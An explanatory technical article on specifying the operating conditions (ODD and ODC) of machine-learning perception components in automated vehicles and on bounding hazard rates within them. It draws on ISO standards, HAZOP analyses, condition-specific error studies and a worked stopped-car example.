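# Specifying the operating conditions of perception components and bounding hazard probability within them

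## Perception components, hazards and operating conditions

A perception component is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. On a car, the data come from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The description is usually a list of objects, with each one's type, distance, width and speed. Other software predicts what those objects will do next, plans a path and operates the brakes and steering. Trains and aircraft can also carry perception components, for instance to detect an obstacle on the track or find a runway in haze. Most perception components rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a model, usually a neural network, to many labelled examples instead of programming the recognition rules by hand.

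Every perception component makes mistakes, and it makes far more in some conditions than in others. Anyone who wants to show that a vehicle is safe must therefore state the conditions in which the vehicle may rely on the component, and show that dangerous mistakes are rare enough in those conditions.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for arguing the safety of perception in automated driving, defines the basic terms. The task is a function *T* that maps each possible sensor input *x* to its correct description *T*(*x*), also called the ground truth. The component is a function *C* that its developers intend to approximate *T*. A frame is one input together with its output, and the frame rate is the number of frames per unit of time. A misperception is a frame in which *C*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*). It is a false negative, or miss, if an object is present in the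 world but absent from the output, and a false positive if an object is in the output but absent from the world. A wrong position or speed is also a misperception.

### Why the task resists a written specification

Nobody can write down the *T* in this definition, although ordinary safety engineering assumes that somebody can. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers refine safety requirements step by step into software, then test each step against its requirement. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, points out that this process presupposes a complete specification. Without one, an assessor cannot trace the software's behaviour back to the hazards it should prevent. The paper gives the example of recognising a pedestrian, a function that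 may be "inherently unspecifiable" because rules capture only part of such a human category and people need examples to convey the rest.

Sources disagree on whether training examples can serve as a specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) accepts that data specify what a learned component should do, but always incompletely, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input lying between known examples will get an answer lying between theirs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) denies that a training set is a specification, because it covers only its own members and a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. Good performance on those members also verifies little, since training fitted the model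 to them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the literature therefore concludes that engineers cannot fully verify perception and that perception tests are in general incomplete.

Engineers can still specify a good deal. Salay and colleagues note that a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete and traceable to hazards, and that partial rules help. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, the software can discard any detection that is. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a safety requirement on perception should contain. The requirement should name the states to perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose, extent, motion and activity, and the features that may make perceiving them harder, such as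 illumination, occlusion, clothing and crowding. For each driving scenario, it should also give a detection range and bounds on uncertainty and timing. Such a requirement sets how reliably the component must find a pedestrian, and in what circumstances, without defining what a pedestrian is. Engineers can check by measurement whether the component meets it.

Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) found it difficult to specify requirements for a whole perception system and often worked with high-level metrics of safety, performance or traffic comfort. One described colleagues who set requirements on sensors, then on data and calibration, then on annotation, hoping that these would together determine the model's accuracy. The same interviewee worried that with machine learning, a small deviation may degrade the whole system completely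 rather than slightly. Such interviews are evidence of how hard engineers find the task, but they don't establish whether a better method would make it easier.

### A running example: the stopped car

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards another car that has stopped in its lane. A camera-based detector delivers ten frames a second. Normally it reports the stopped car early, and the planning software brakes gently, at 1 m/s². Stopping takes 112.5 metres with gentle braking and about 14 metres with full braking, at 8 m/s². The difference is slack. If the detector misses the stopped car in one frame, the moving car covers 1.5 metres without braking and then brakes slightly harder to compensate. If the detector keeps missing the stopped car, the slack runs out and even full braking comes too late.

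Four terms are easy to confuse in this example. The misperception is the detector's failure to report the stopped car in a frame. The hazardous behaviour is that of the whole vehicle, which goes too long without braking. The hazard is the resulting potential for a rear-end collision. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any fault, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health.

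Each step in this sequence can occur without leading to the next. As Salay and colleagues stress, a miss may be benign if the missed object is far away, while the same miss close to the vehicle may be hazardous. A failure to brake does no damage on an empty road. Even with the stopped car in the lane, an attentive driver may take over in time, or the stopped car may drive off. In ISO 21448's terms, the scenario and the lack of control over it contribute to the harm but are not its source. A hazard rate therefore counts dangerous situations, only some of which end in injury.

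Something in the scene usually starts the sequence, perhaps low sun behind the stopped car or paint close in colour to the road. A triggering condition, ISO's term for such a circumstance, activates a weakness already in the system. The standard's own example is a false detection, rather than a miss like the stopped car. An emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard unnecessarily. A detector that reported cars everywhere would never miss one, but its false detections would also be dangerous.

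### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A camera can perform poorly in low sun without being broken, so two standards divide the subject between them. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), covers faults. It defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail", where an element is a part of the system and an item is, roughly, the whole system. Loose connectors and programming mistakes are both faults. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may lie in the specification, as when the developers made no provision for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short or a classifier is not accurate enough.

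Missed detections fall mostly under this second standard. When the detector misses the stopped car against the sun, the camera, processor and code may all be working as designed. The National Academies list several causes. The image may be ambiguous, especially at a distance or in low light, rain, fog or dust. The training data may have gaps or wrong labels. Learning methods also tend to favour common cases over rare ones, and they pick up accidental patterns in the data. For example, one system that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

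A miss caused by a failing camera or corrupted memory remains a matter for ISO 26262. The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention. In 2017, before the first version of ISO 21448 appeared, Salay and colleagues classed defects in a training set as a type of fault specific to machine learning, and concluded that the existing failure analysis still applied to them. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults of design rather than random breakdowns. It keeps the two separate because they call for different countermeasures and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe.

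ISO 26262 assumes that a hardware element has a constant failure rate, λ. A single constant rate cannot describe a detector that seldom misses a car at noon but often misses one in fog. The detector's error rate is meaningful only for stated conditions or a stated mixture of them.

### Operational design domain and operational design conditions

Such a statement is usually called an operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering society SAE International's document on the levels of driving automation, which run from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). SAE J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which the developers specifically designed a driving automation system. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. "Divided highways, by day,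 without fog" would be a crude ODD.

Usage differs over whether the operational design domain (ODD) includes the vehicle's own state. China's national standard GB/T 40429-2021, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), restricts the ODD to external conditions such as roads, traffic, weather and light. It uses a wider term, operational design condition (ODC), for the ODD together with the status of the vehicle, the status of the driver and occupants, and anything else the function needs. Under the standard, a Level 5 system has no limit on its ODD but may activate only within its ODC. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* that ODC should supersede ODD in regulation because the vehicle's internal status also determines whether it can operate safely.

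Other standards separate the ODD and the ODC less clearly. A note in ISO 21448 includes vehicle speed, computing capabilities and sensor capabilities in the ODD, so its ODD covers much of what the Chinese standard calls the ODC. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which sets out how to specify an ODD, sorts conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements, and counts the vehicle itself among the dynamic elements. It covers the ODC in Annex A, "including vehicle internal aspects to the ODD", which is informative and so offers guidance but imposes no requirements. The standards differ more in terminology than in engineering, but the difference can mislead, because a claim that a detector works "within its ODD" may or may not assume a clean lens.

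From here on, ODD means the external conditions alone, and ODC means the ODD together with the required internal state, such as speed, sensor health and the state of the vehicle and its occupants. Both terms apply to a single component as well as to a whole vehicle. This is consistent with ISO 34503, whose taxonomy is also meant for suppliers of components and subcomponents to use when they define what their products can do. The ODC of the detector in the running example might require daylight, no fog, rain below a stated intensity, a speed of at most 15 metres per second, a calibrated camera and a clean windscreen in front of it. A radar in the same vehicle would have a different ODC, and the vehicle's ODC would depend on how it combines the two components.

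An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, which may differ from the conditions it encounters. ISO 34503 therefore uses separate terms for the conditions in the place of deployment (the target operational domain) and those around the vehicle at a given moment (the current operational domain). If the place of deployment has foggy mornings and the ODD excludes fog, the system needs a safe way to stop or hand over control when fog arrives.

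### Errors per frame, per encounter and per hour

Salay and colleagues illustrate a common gap in safety arguments with two claims from an earlier template by Bloomfield and colleagues. One is that, with 95% confidence, the vehicle is involved in an average of at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Both claims are clear and testable, but the template has no argument linking the detection rate per image to the crash rate per mile.

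A probability per frame is the chance that a single frame, taken at random from stated conditions, contains a given misperception. Developers can estimate it directly from a set of labelled images. A probability per encounter is the chance that, during one complete pass through a scenario, such as one approach to a stopped car, misses occur in a sequence that makes the vehicle behave dangerously. A rate per hour also depends on exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets the scenario. If the vehicle approaches two stopped cars an hour and one approach in a million goes wrong, the hazard occurs at a rate of two per million hours. Safety limits are often hourly rates, and ISO 21448 mentions a maximum number of incidents per hour as one possible criterion. Its examples of test targets include a per-encounter figure, one hazardous behaviour in a given number of parking manoeuvres.

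Converting a failure rate per encounter into a rate per hour takes one multiplication, but converting a rate per frame into a rate per encounter is much harder, because it depends on whether misses in successive frames are independent. Suppose the detector misses a stopped car in 1% of frames, and twenty misses in a row are enough to cause a collision. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given run of twenty frames consists entirely of misses is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is negligible. Now suppose that one stopped car in a hundred has a surface the camera can't pick up, and that the detector misses this car in every frame and never misses the others. The rate per frame is still 1%, but one approach in a hundred ends without braking. The two detectors could get the same score on a set of test images. Salay and colleagues note that errors due to rain or snow may occur independently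 in each frame, whereas errors due to the reflectance of a car's surface will recur for as long as that car is in view.

Engineers use these concepts in sequence. They identify the conditions that degrade the component and specify the ODC within which it must work. For each hazard, they set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate they will accept. They work out which patterns of error, such as twenty misses in a row, would make the vehicle behave dangerously in a given scenario. They then calculate an upper bound on the hazard rate from the exposure, the frequency of each condition and the error rates within it, and compare this bound with the tolerable rate. The error rates come from tests, with an allowance for the limited sample size. The bound holds only inside the ODC, so a monitor must check during operation that the vehicle remains within it. Finally, engineers bring all of this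 together in an assurance case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to show an assessor why the system is acceptably safe.

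## Finding the conditions that degrade perception

To specify the limits within which a detector is reliable, engineers need to know which conditions make it err. Fog and darkness are obvious candidates, but a row of identical posts or a reflection inside the lens is easier to overlook. Engineers look for such conditions by analysing how each stage of perception could go wrong and by testing the detector to compare its error rates on different kinds of image.

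### Guideword analysis of the output

The usual analysis is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed for flows through pipework. Analysts take a property of the flow, such as its pressure, and combine it with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination they ask what it would mean, what could cause it and what would follow.

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) adapted the method to perception. Molloy and McDermid divide an automated vehicle's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and they look for errors at the point where understanding passes its description of the surroundings to deciding. The planning software has no other source to check that description against.

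The analysts first describe a scenario: the type of road, the weather in which the function should work, and what counts as success or failure. They then pick a function, such as emergency braking, and a piece of information it needs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and apply ten guidewords to it. "No" means a missed object and "as well as" a false one. "More" means several false objects, "less" several missed ones, and "part of" a missing element of the scene. "Other than" means a wrong class, and "reverse" a wrong sign, such as a pedestrian walking towards the car instead of away. "Early" and "late" are timing errors. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" for an object that appears, vanishes and reappears. The analysts record the results in a table, where each row gives the deviation, the hazard, the situation, the consequences, the credible causes and any safety requirement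 that follows.

Several of the guidewords match errors in real systems. A Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"), and a system for finding the painted lines on a taxiway also picked up the joints in the concrete ("more"). The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact ("late"), after reclassifying her repeatedly ("intermittent"). Uber's software discarded her past movement at every reclassification, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. Analysts could not have judged how dangerous the reclassification was without knowing how the software used the detector's output.

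The quality of the tables depends on the people who fill them in. Molloy and McDermid's emergency-braking table lists braking too early as the effect of overestimating distance and braking too late as the effect of underestimating it, which is the wrong way round. Their cruise-control table has the effects right. The causes in the tables are also too coarse to help someone decide whether to exclude spray or low sun from the ODD. A typical entry is "environmental factors degrade sensor data".

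### Tracing causes along the path of the light

A HAZOP of the sensing chain can supply the missing detail. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues modelled computer vision as a flow of information carried by light. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets one or more objects, and reaches an observer, whose optics and electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. They define a potential hazard as anything that loses or distorts information on the way, which is broader than ISO's definition of a hazard.

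They split this model into seven locations, each with its own parameters. The parameters of the medium, for example, are its transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. Combining the 52 parameters with 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations. At least three of the authors worked through each location independently and then compared results, to guard against slips like the one in the braking table. The work took nine experts, including Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, a year. It produced 947 meaningful entries, since one combination can have several meanings.

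The two analyses complement each other in the running example of the stopped car. CV-HAZOP traces how a physical condition affects the image, and the perception HAZOP traces how an error in the output affects the vehicle.

| Condition | Location, parameter and guideword | Effect on the image | Error in the output | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind the stopped car | Light source, intensity: more | Overexposure hides the car's outline | No: car missing | Does not brake |
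| Spray from traffic alongside | Medium, particles: more | Edges blur and contrast fluctuates | Intermittent: car comes and goes | Brakes, releases, brakes again |
| Trailer carrying a boat | Object, shape: other than | Outline unlike the vehicles in the training data | Other than: classed as a roadside structure | Brakes late, or not at all |

The error column is a conjecture until someone tests it, but the conjecture can be based partly on physics. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey for railways, distinguishes rain, snow and hail, which make brightness fluctuate and block parts of the view, from fog and haze, which steadily lower contrast. Spray resembles rain, so intermittent misses are plausible. In fog, a detector is more likely to miss the stopped car in every frame until the car is close. Each row can also be turned into a requirement.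 For low sun, the requirement might be that the detector report a stopped car at a given distance when the sun is directly behind it, or that a radar confirm that the lane is clear.

Zendel and colleagues also used the list to check what existing test data cover. They judged 289 of the entries relevant to stereo vision, which estimates distance from a pair of images. Of three popular datasets, KITTI covered the most entries, with 76, or about a quarter. Many effects of the medium, of multiple light sources and of the sensor were missing from all three. They then outlined the areas of each image that showed a listed hazard and ran six algorithms. The share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the share in the whole image. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) confirmed on five datasets and nine algorithms that frames with hazards tend to be the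 difficult ones.

This is good evidence that experts with the checklist can recognise difficult scenes, but not that the checklist is complete. Testing may not reveal the gaps. In KITTI, for example, the reference distances come from a laser scanner, which works poorly on the same reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces as the cameras. The scanner supplied a reference for 46% of pixels overall but only 37% inside the hazard outlines, where errors are most likely.

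Analysis also misses causes that nobody thinks of. CV-HAZOP describes vision in general, not a particular network with its own training data. Questions about light or lenses would not have revealed that a classifier relied on snow in the background to tell one kind of animal from another.

### Sorting conditions by their role

A list of hundreds of conditions needs sorting, because a condition can make the detector err, or make an error dangerous, or both. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, classify conditions this way in STEAM, their refinement of ISO 21448's account of how insufficiencies lead to harm. They ask whether a condition affects the system's input, and whether it affects the translation of hazardous behaviour into harm. Taking lack of braking as the hazardous behaviour and a camera as the sensor, the four combinations are:

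| | Affects whether lack of braking leads to harm | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the sensor input** | Presence of an obstacle ahead | Colour of the obstacle |
| **Does not affect the sensor input** | Road friction | Irrelevant conditions, such as the colour of the car's own seats |

To judge how severe a lack of braking would be, engineers need only the left-hand column and a simple model of how the vehicle should drive. They can leave out paint, glare and camera settings. When they look for causes, they add the remaining conditions that affect the input. A condition must affect the input to be part of a triggering condition, but affecting the input is not enough. For example, a detector may miss a grey car for reasons unrelated to its colour.

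Conditions the camera cannot see, such as road friction, still belong in the analysis. In the running example, full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 14 metres. If a slippery road allows only 4 m/s², stopping takes 28 metres, and a shorter run of misses is enough to cause a collision. Rain both lowers friction and degrades the image, so misses become more frequent when the car can tolerate fewer of them. An analysis that varied friction and image quality separately would understate the danger. How conditions are sorted also depends on the sensor, since paint colour affects a camera but hardly affects a radar.

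### Error rates by condition

The most direct test is to run the detector on images from each condition and compare the results. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them without further training in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. Scores fell most at night for every detector, by 50% to 63%. They fell by 19% to 35% in rain and by 16% to 24% in snow, and barely changed in fog.

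These averages hide large differences between types of object. For YOLO11m, the detector with the best score in clear weather, the losses were:

| Object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in the night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Person | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 829 |
| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% | 57 |
| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% | 22 |

A safety analysis needs separate rates of misses and false detections, not a combined score. For Faster R-CNN, another of the five detectors, the share of cars missed rose from 19% in clear daylight to 32% at night, and the share of its car detections that were correct fell from 48% to 18%. A vehicle relying on this detector would therefore fail to brake more often at night and brake unnecessarily more often.

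Two features of the study limit what engineers can conclude from it. First, the truck figures are based on very few trucks. At night, each of the five detectors found between 5 and 9 of the 22 trucks, and the true detection rate of a detector that found 5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. Second, the clear images come from one dataset and the others from another. Mahin and colleagues attribute the whole loss to weather and light, but differences in cameras, streets or the look of local buses could account for part of it. Snow alone doesn't obviously explain why buses lost more than half their score in snow while cars lost almost nothing.

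The lack of effect from fog is hard to interpret because the label "fog" covers everything from thin mist to a visibility of a few car lengths. Real images of the densest fog are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one well-known test set, Foggy Driving, contains 101 images. Testing on a dataset, however large, doesn't measure a detector's error rate in conditions the dataset lacks.

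### Searching for weak subgroups

Mahin and colleagues chose their conditions in advance, but a detector may perform poorly on a narrower group that no one thought to examine separately, such as people carrying umbrellas at dusk. Methods for weak-subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, search test results for groups with unusually high error rates.

Finding the conditions that degrade perception is hard mainly because images rarely come with descriptions. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from dimensions that safety experts might list in an ODD, such as occlusion or clothing colour. They use CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to label every object along these dimensions. A search algorithm then groups the objects by single labels and pairs of labels, and ranks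 the groups by error rate and size.

Automatic labels are often wrong, and wrong labels dilute a weakness. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the cars labelled "in spray" and 6% of the others, but only 60% of the "spray" labels are right, against 95% of the "no spray" labels. Write e₁ and e₀ for the two observed miss rates, and p₁ and p₀ for the shares of correct labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true miss rate in spray as

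(e₁p₀ − e₀(1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1),

which here gives about 30%, half as high again as the observed rate. They estimate p₁ and p₀ by having people check 60 samples of each label.

They tested this on a classifier for recognising a person in 202,599 portrait photographs, which had human labels to check against. The classifier often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the observed error rate was 38%, the corrected rate was 61% and the rate under human labels was 69%. The correction can also overestimate the error rate, which is safer than underestimating it. For people in hats without a beard, it gave 69% when the true rate was 51%. The formula assumes that the classifier's errors do not depend on whether the label is right, and their experiments showed that this does not always hold. The assumption looks especially doubtful on the road, because darkness and occlusion can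 make CLIP mislabel an image and also make the detector miss a pedestrian.

This method finds weaknesses only along the dimensions on the list. Other methods cluster images that a neural network represents similarly, so they could reveal weaknesses along dimensions that aren't on the list. Gannamaneni and colleagues compared three of these methods and found that it was hard to tell what the images in the top cluster had in common. An engineer needs to be able to describe a group of images to exclude it from the ODD or collect more examples of it.

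In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to widen the search while keeping the descriptions. A language model proposes descriptions of possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and the method derives others from patterns in the images. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a proposal only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves, since a high error rate in a group might come from bad grouping. On a benchmark of weaknesses defined by three experts, precision among the ten highest-ranked results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The benchmark can't show whether the method finds weaknesses that the experts overlooked, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every detector error outside the defined groups with the correct answer.

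A search through many groups will also turn up weaknesses that do not exist. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if there is nothing to find. Subgroup searches make far more comparisons. Nine yes-or-no dimensions, taken singly and in pairs, give 162 groups, so about eight would look weak by chance.

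Statistical corrections reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each group. *SubROC* (2025) also splits the data, searching for groups in one part and testing them in the other. It compares each candidate group's score with those of 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. Testing on fresh data also helps because groups that stand out in a search do so partly through bad luck, so the search tends to overestimate their error rates.

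Stricter tests are more likely to miss a real weakness in a small group, such as the 22 trucks, so a group that fails to reach significance has not been shown to be safe. A missed weakness could kill someone, whereas a false alarm leads to some extra data collection or an unnecessary limit on the ODD. It is therefore reasonable to search with a lenient threshold and then gather new images of every suspicious group.

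### Controlled degradation and human vision

When real images of poor conditions are scarce, engineers can degrade clear ones. Koschmieder's model, a common model of uniform fog, multiplies an object's contrast by e^(−βd), where d is the object's distance and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.12 per metre, a car 14 metres away keeps about 19% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps about 0.25%. A tester can raise β step by step on the same scenes to find where detection begins to fail. This avoids the differences in location and camera that complicate comparisons between datasets.

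*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) used graded synthetic fog to compare detectors trained on different fog densities. Detectors trained on light and moderate fog performed about as well as those trained only on very heavy fog, and sometimes better. This is probably because very heavy fog removes information that no training can restore, which is a reason to exclude such fog from the ODD rather than train for it. However, synthetic fog includes only the effects that are modelled, and uniform fog lacks drifting banks, glow around headlights and droplets on the windscreen.

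Controlled degradation shows how performance declines but not how much decline is acceptable. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human recognition as the standard, so a change to an image that does not affect people's recognition should not affect the component's either. They used CV-HAZOP to select eight transformations that correspond to real hazards, including changes in brightness and contrast, defocus blur, frost and added noise.

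The same setting can ruin one image and barely alter another, so the study measured the visible change. The measure is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard score of how much visual information survives. About 2,000 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then said whether it showed a car. For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images, and others judged the originals, for 80,000 judgements in all. The limit of the required range is the amount of change at which human accuracy falls significantly below its level on the originals. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.87 for brightness, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour jitter.

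Within that range, one requirement is that the component be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Another is that it give the same answers on both, which engineers can check without labelled images. A model can do well on one requirement and poorly on the other. Under JPEG compression, one model ranked second of seven for accuracy but last for consistency.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some failed clearly and others only narrowly. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when contrast changed. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost only 0.45 percentage points under added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61. It failed because the upper limit of the estimated loss, 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 points, was above zero. Under this rule, a model that lost no accuracy would still fail about 95 times in 100, since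 random variation would usually leave the upper limit above zero. A requirement that allowed a small stated loss would better separate harmless models from bad ones.

The human limits also depend on the images used to measure them. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a set of much smaller, blurrier images, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment for a new camera or type of scene. The limits also depend on the number of participants, because a larger experiment would detect smaller declines in human accuracy. Participants had to say whether a still photograph showed a car, which is easier than locating one at a distance in moving traffic. Hu and colleagues sampled the settings of each transformation evenly, and they point out that heavy snow matters less to a vehicle in the tropics. A component's average accuracy over such a sample therefore doesn't measure its accuracy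 on the road, which depends on how often each level of degradation occurs there.

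## Writing the conditions down and drawing their boundary

Fog makes a detector miss cars, so engineers have to specify how much fog is too much. They need a limit for each condition that a tester, an assessor and the vehicle itself would all apply in the same way. Experts usually write these limits early in development, drawing on standards. A newer method calculates the boundary afterwards from recorded data. This can capture combinations of conditions that experts struggle to write down, but it does not settle what can be concluded about the detector from those data.

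### The tree of attributes

ISO 34503 arranges its three groups of conditions (scenery, environment and dynamic elements) as a tree. The scenery branch divides into zones, drivable area, junctions and several kinds of structure, and drivable area divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The environment branch covers weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity, with temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall under weather. Authors choose how far down the tree to go. A city council buying a shuttle service may need less detail than the manufacturer that has to prove the shuttle safe. But an author who permits "rain" without subdividing it permits every kind of rain.

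China's standard for writing an ODC, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45312-2025* (2025), attaches a requirement to each element of its own tree. The ODC's writer marks an expressway or a guardrail "allowed" or "not allowed", and gives a size or a range for potholes, cracks or the sideways slope of the road. The system must recognise an element marked either way. If the element is allowed, the system must carry on driving. If it is not, the system must respond sensibly, by refusing to start or by ending automated driving in a controlled way.

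The Chinese standard also requires that the system be able to identify every element continuously, which rules out some exclusions. For example, the ODC can't exclude stopped cars whose surface the camera can't pick up, because the system would have to see such a car to know that it was excluded. Conditions of this kind have to stay inside the boundary and count towards the error rate. Low sun can be excluded, because a vehicle can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading.

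### Statements with measurable limits

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) builds an ODD from statements that compare one attribute with one value, such as "speed < 60 km/h" or "road type = motorway". The comparison has to make sense for the attribute, so "road type > motorway" is not a statement. Each statement is true or false at a particular time and place. The place matters for perception because the air can be clear around the vehicle but foggy 100 metres ahead, where another car has stopped.

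The definition format in ISO 34503 allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional expressions. An inclusion names what the system can handle, and an exclusion removes part of it. A conditional makes one limit depend on another condition, such as a lower top speed on a wet road. Without conditionals, a single top speed would have to cover all weather, and it would be either too fast in rain or needlessly slow in the dry.

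Whoever writes the specification must also decide how to treat conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for this in OpenODD, a format from ASAM, an industry association that publishes vehicle-testing standards. In restrictive mode, anything unspecified is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside. The mode can apply to the whole ODD or to single attributes. Restrictive mode is the safer default because it excludes conditions that nobody considered, such as hail. Applied to every attribute, however, it would also exclude roads with harmless features that nobody listed.

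No ODD definition can cover everything in the place of deployment, so ISO asks for an objective boundary. "Light rain" is not objective on its own, since two testers could disagree about it and a vehicle cannot evaluate it. ISO's taxonomy therefore ties light rain to a range in millimetres per hour (*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, by Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025, reproduces part of the taxonomy). A numerical limit also lets testers place a scenario inside, outside or exactly on the boundary. GB/T 45312 also calls for objectivity but doesn't always achieve it. For lane markings, it gives "clear" and "blurred" as examples of acceptable quality, but a contrast ratio between paint and road would be easier to test.

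ISO 34503 does not cover how to test or monitor the attributes. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to writing ODDs under the ISO standard, with more grammar and examples. Its 2020 edition was a standalone taxonomy that contributed to the ISO standard.

### A specification for the stopped car

In the running example, the required detection distance can set the limit on fog. The detector should report the stopped car from 112.5 metres away, in time for gentle braking. Suppose tests show that the detector needs at least 20% of the car's original contrast. Under Koschmieder's model, e^(−112.5β) must then be at least 0.2, so the fog density β can be at most 0.0143 per metre. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is about 3/β, so the condition "no fog" can be replaced with "visibility of at least 210 metres".

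The speed limit on wet roads can come from the braking distance. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car can still stop within its dry-road distance of 14 metres, provided it travels no faster than √(2 × 4 × 14.06), or 10.6 metres per second. With illustrative values for the other limits, the specification might read:

| Kind | Statement | How the vehicle can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Road type is divided highway | Map and position |
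| Included | Daylight of at least 1,000 lux | Light sensor |
| Included | Visibility of at least 210 m | Visibility sensor or roadside weather station |
| Included | Rainfall of at most 2 mm/h | Rain sensor |
| Included | Speed of at most 15 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Included | Dirt on at most 1% of the windscreen in front of the camera | Image check |
| Excluded | Sun less than 15° above the horizon and within 20° of the direction of travel | Time, position and heading |
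| Conditional | If the road is wet, speed of at most 10.6 m/s | Road-wetness sensor and wheel sensors |

The vehicle is within its ODC if every included statement is true, the excluded one is false and the conditional holds. At 12 metres per second on a wet road in 1 mm/h of rain, the vehicle satisfies every included statement but breaks the conditional. It can return to its ODC by slowing down, but not if the rain rises to 3 mm/h.

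### Machine-readable specifications

A specification with hundreds of attributes is hard to check by eye. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automatically translates one into logic that a solver can process. The user writes the conditions in YAML, a plain-text format of indented lists, and groups them under operators such as INCLUDE_AND and EXCLUDE_OR. In one example, the ODD of a parking assistant includes spaces more than 12 metres long on a curve. The ODD excludes any space that combines a bad surface (a puddle or snow) with a bad location (on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane). Given a 13-metre space on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder, the solver reports that the situation and the ODD cannot both hold, so the situation is outside the ODD.

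The solver can also check the ODD alone for contradictions. If a later edit to the running example added a requirement for visibility below 200 metres, no situation could satisfy the specification, and the solver would detect this at once. It would not detect a limit that was wrong but consistent with the other conditions, such as 210 metres.

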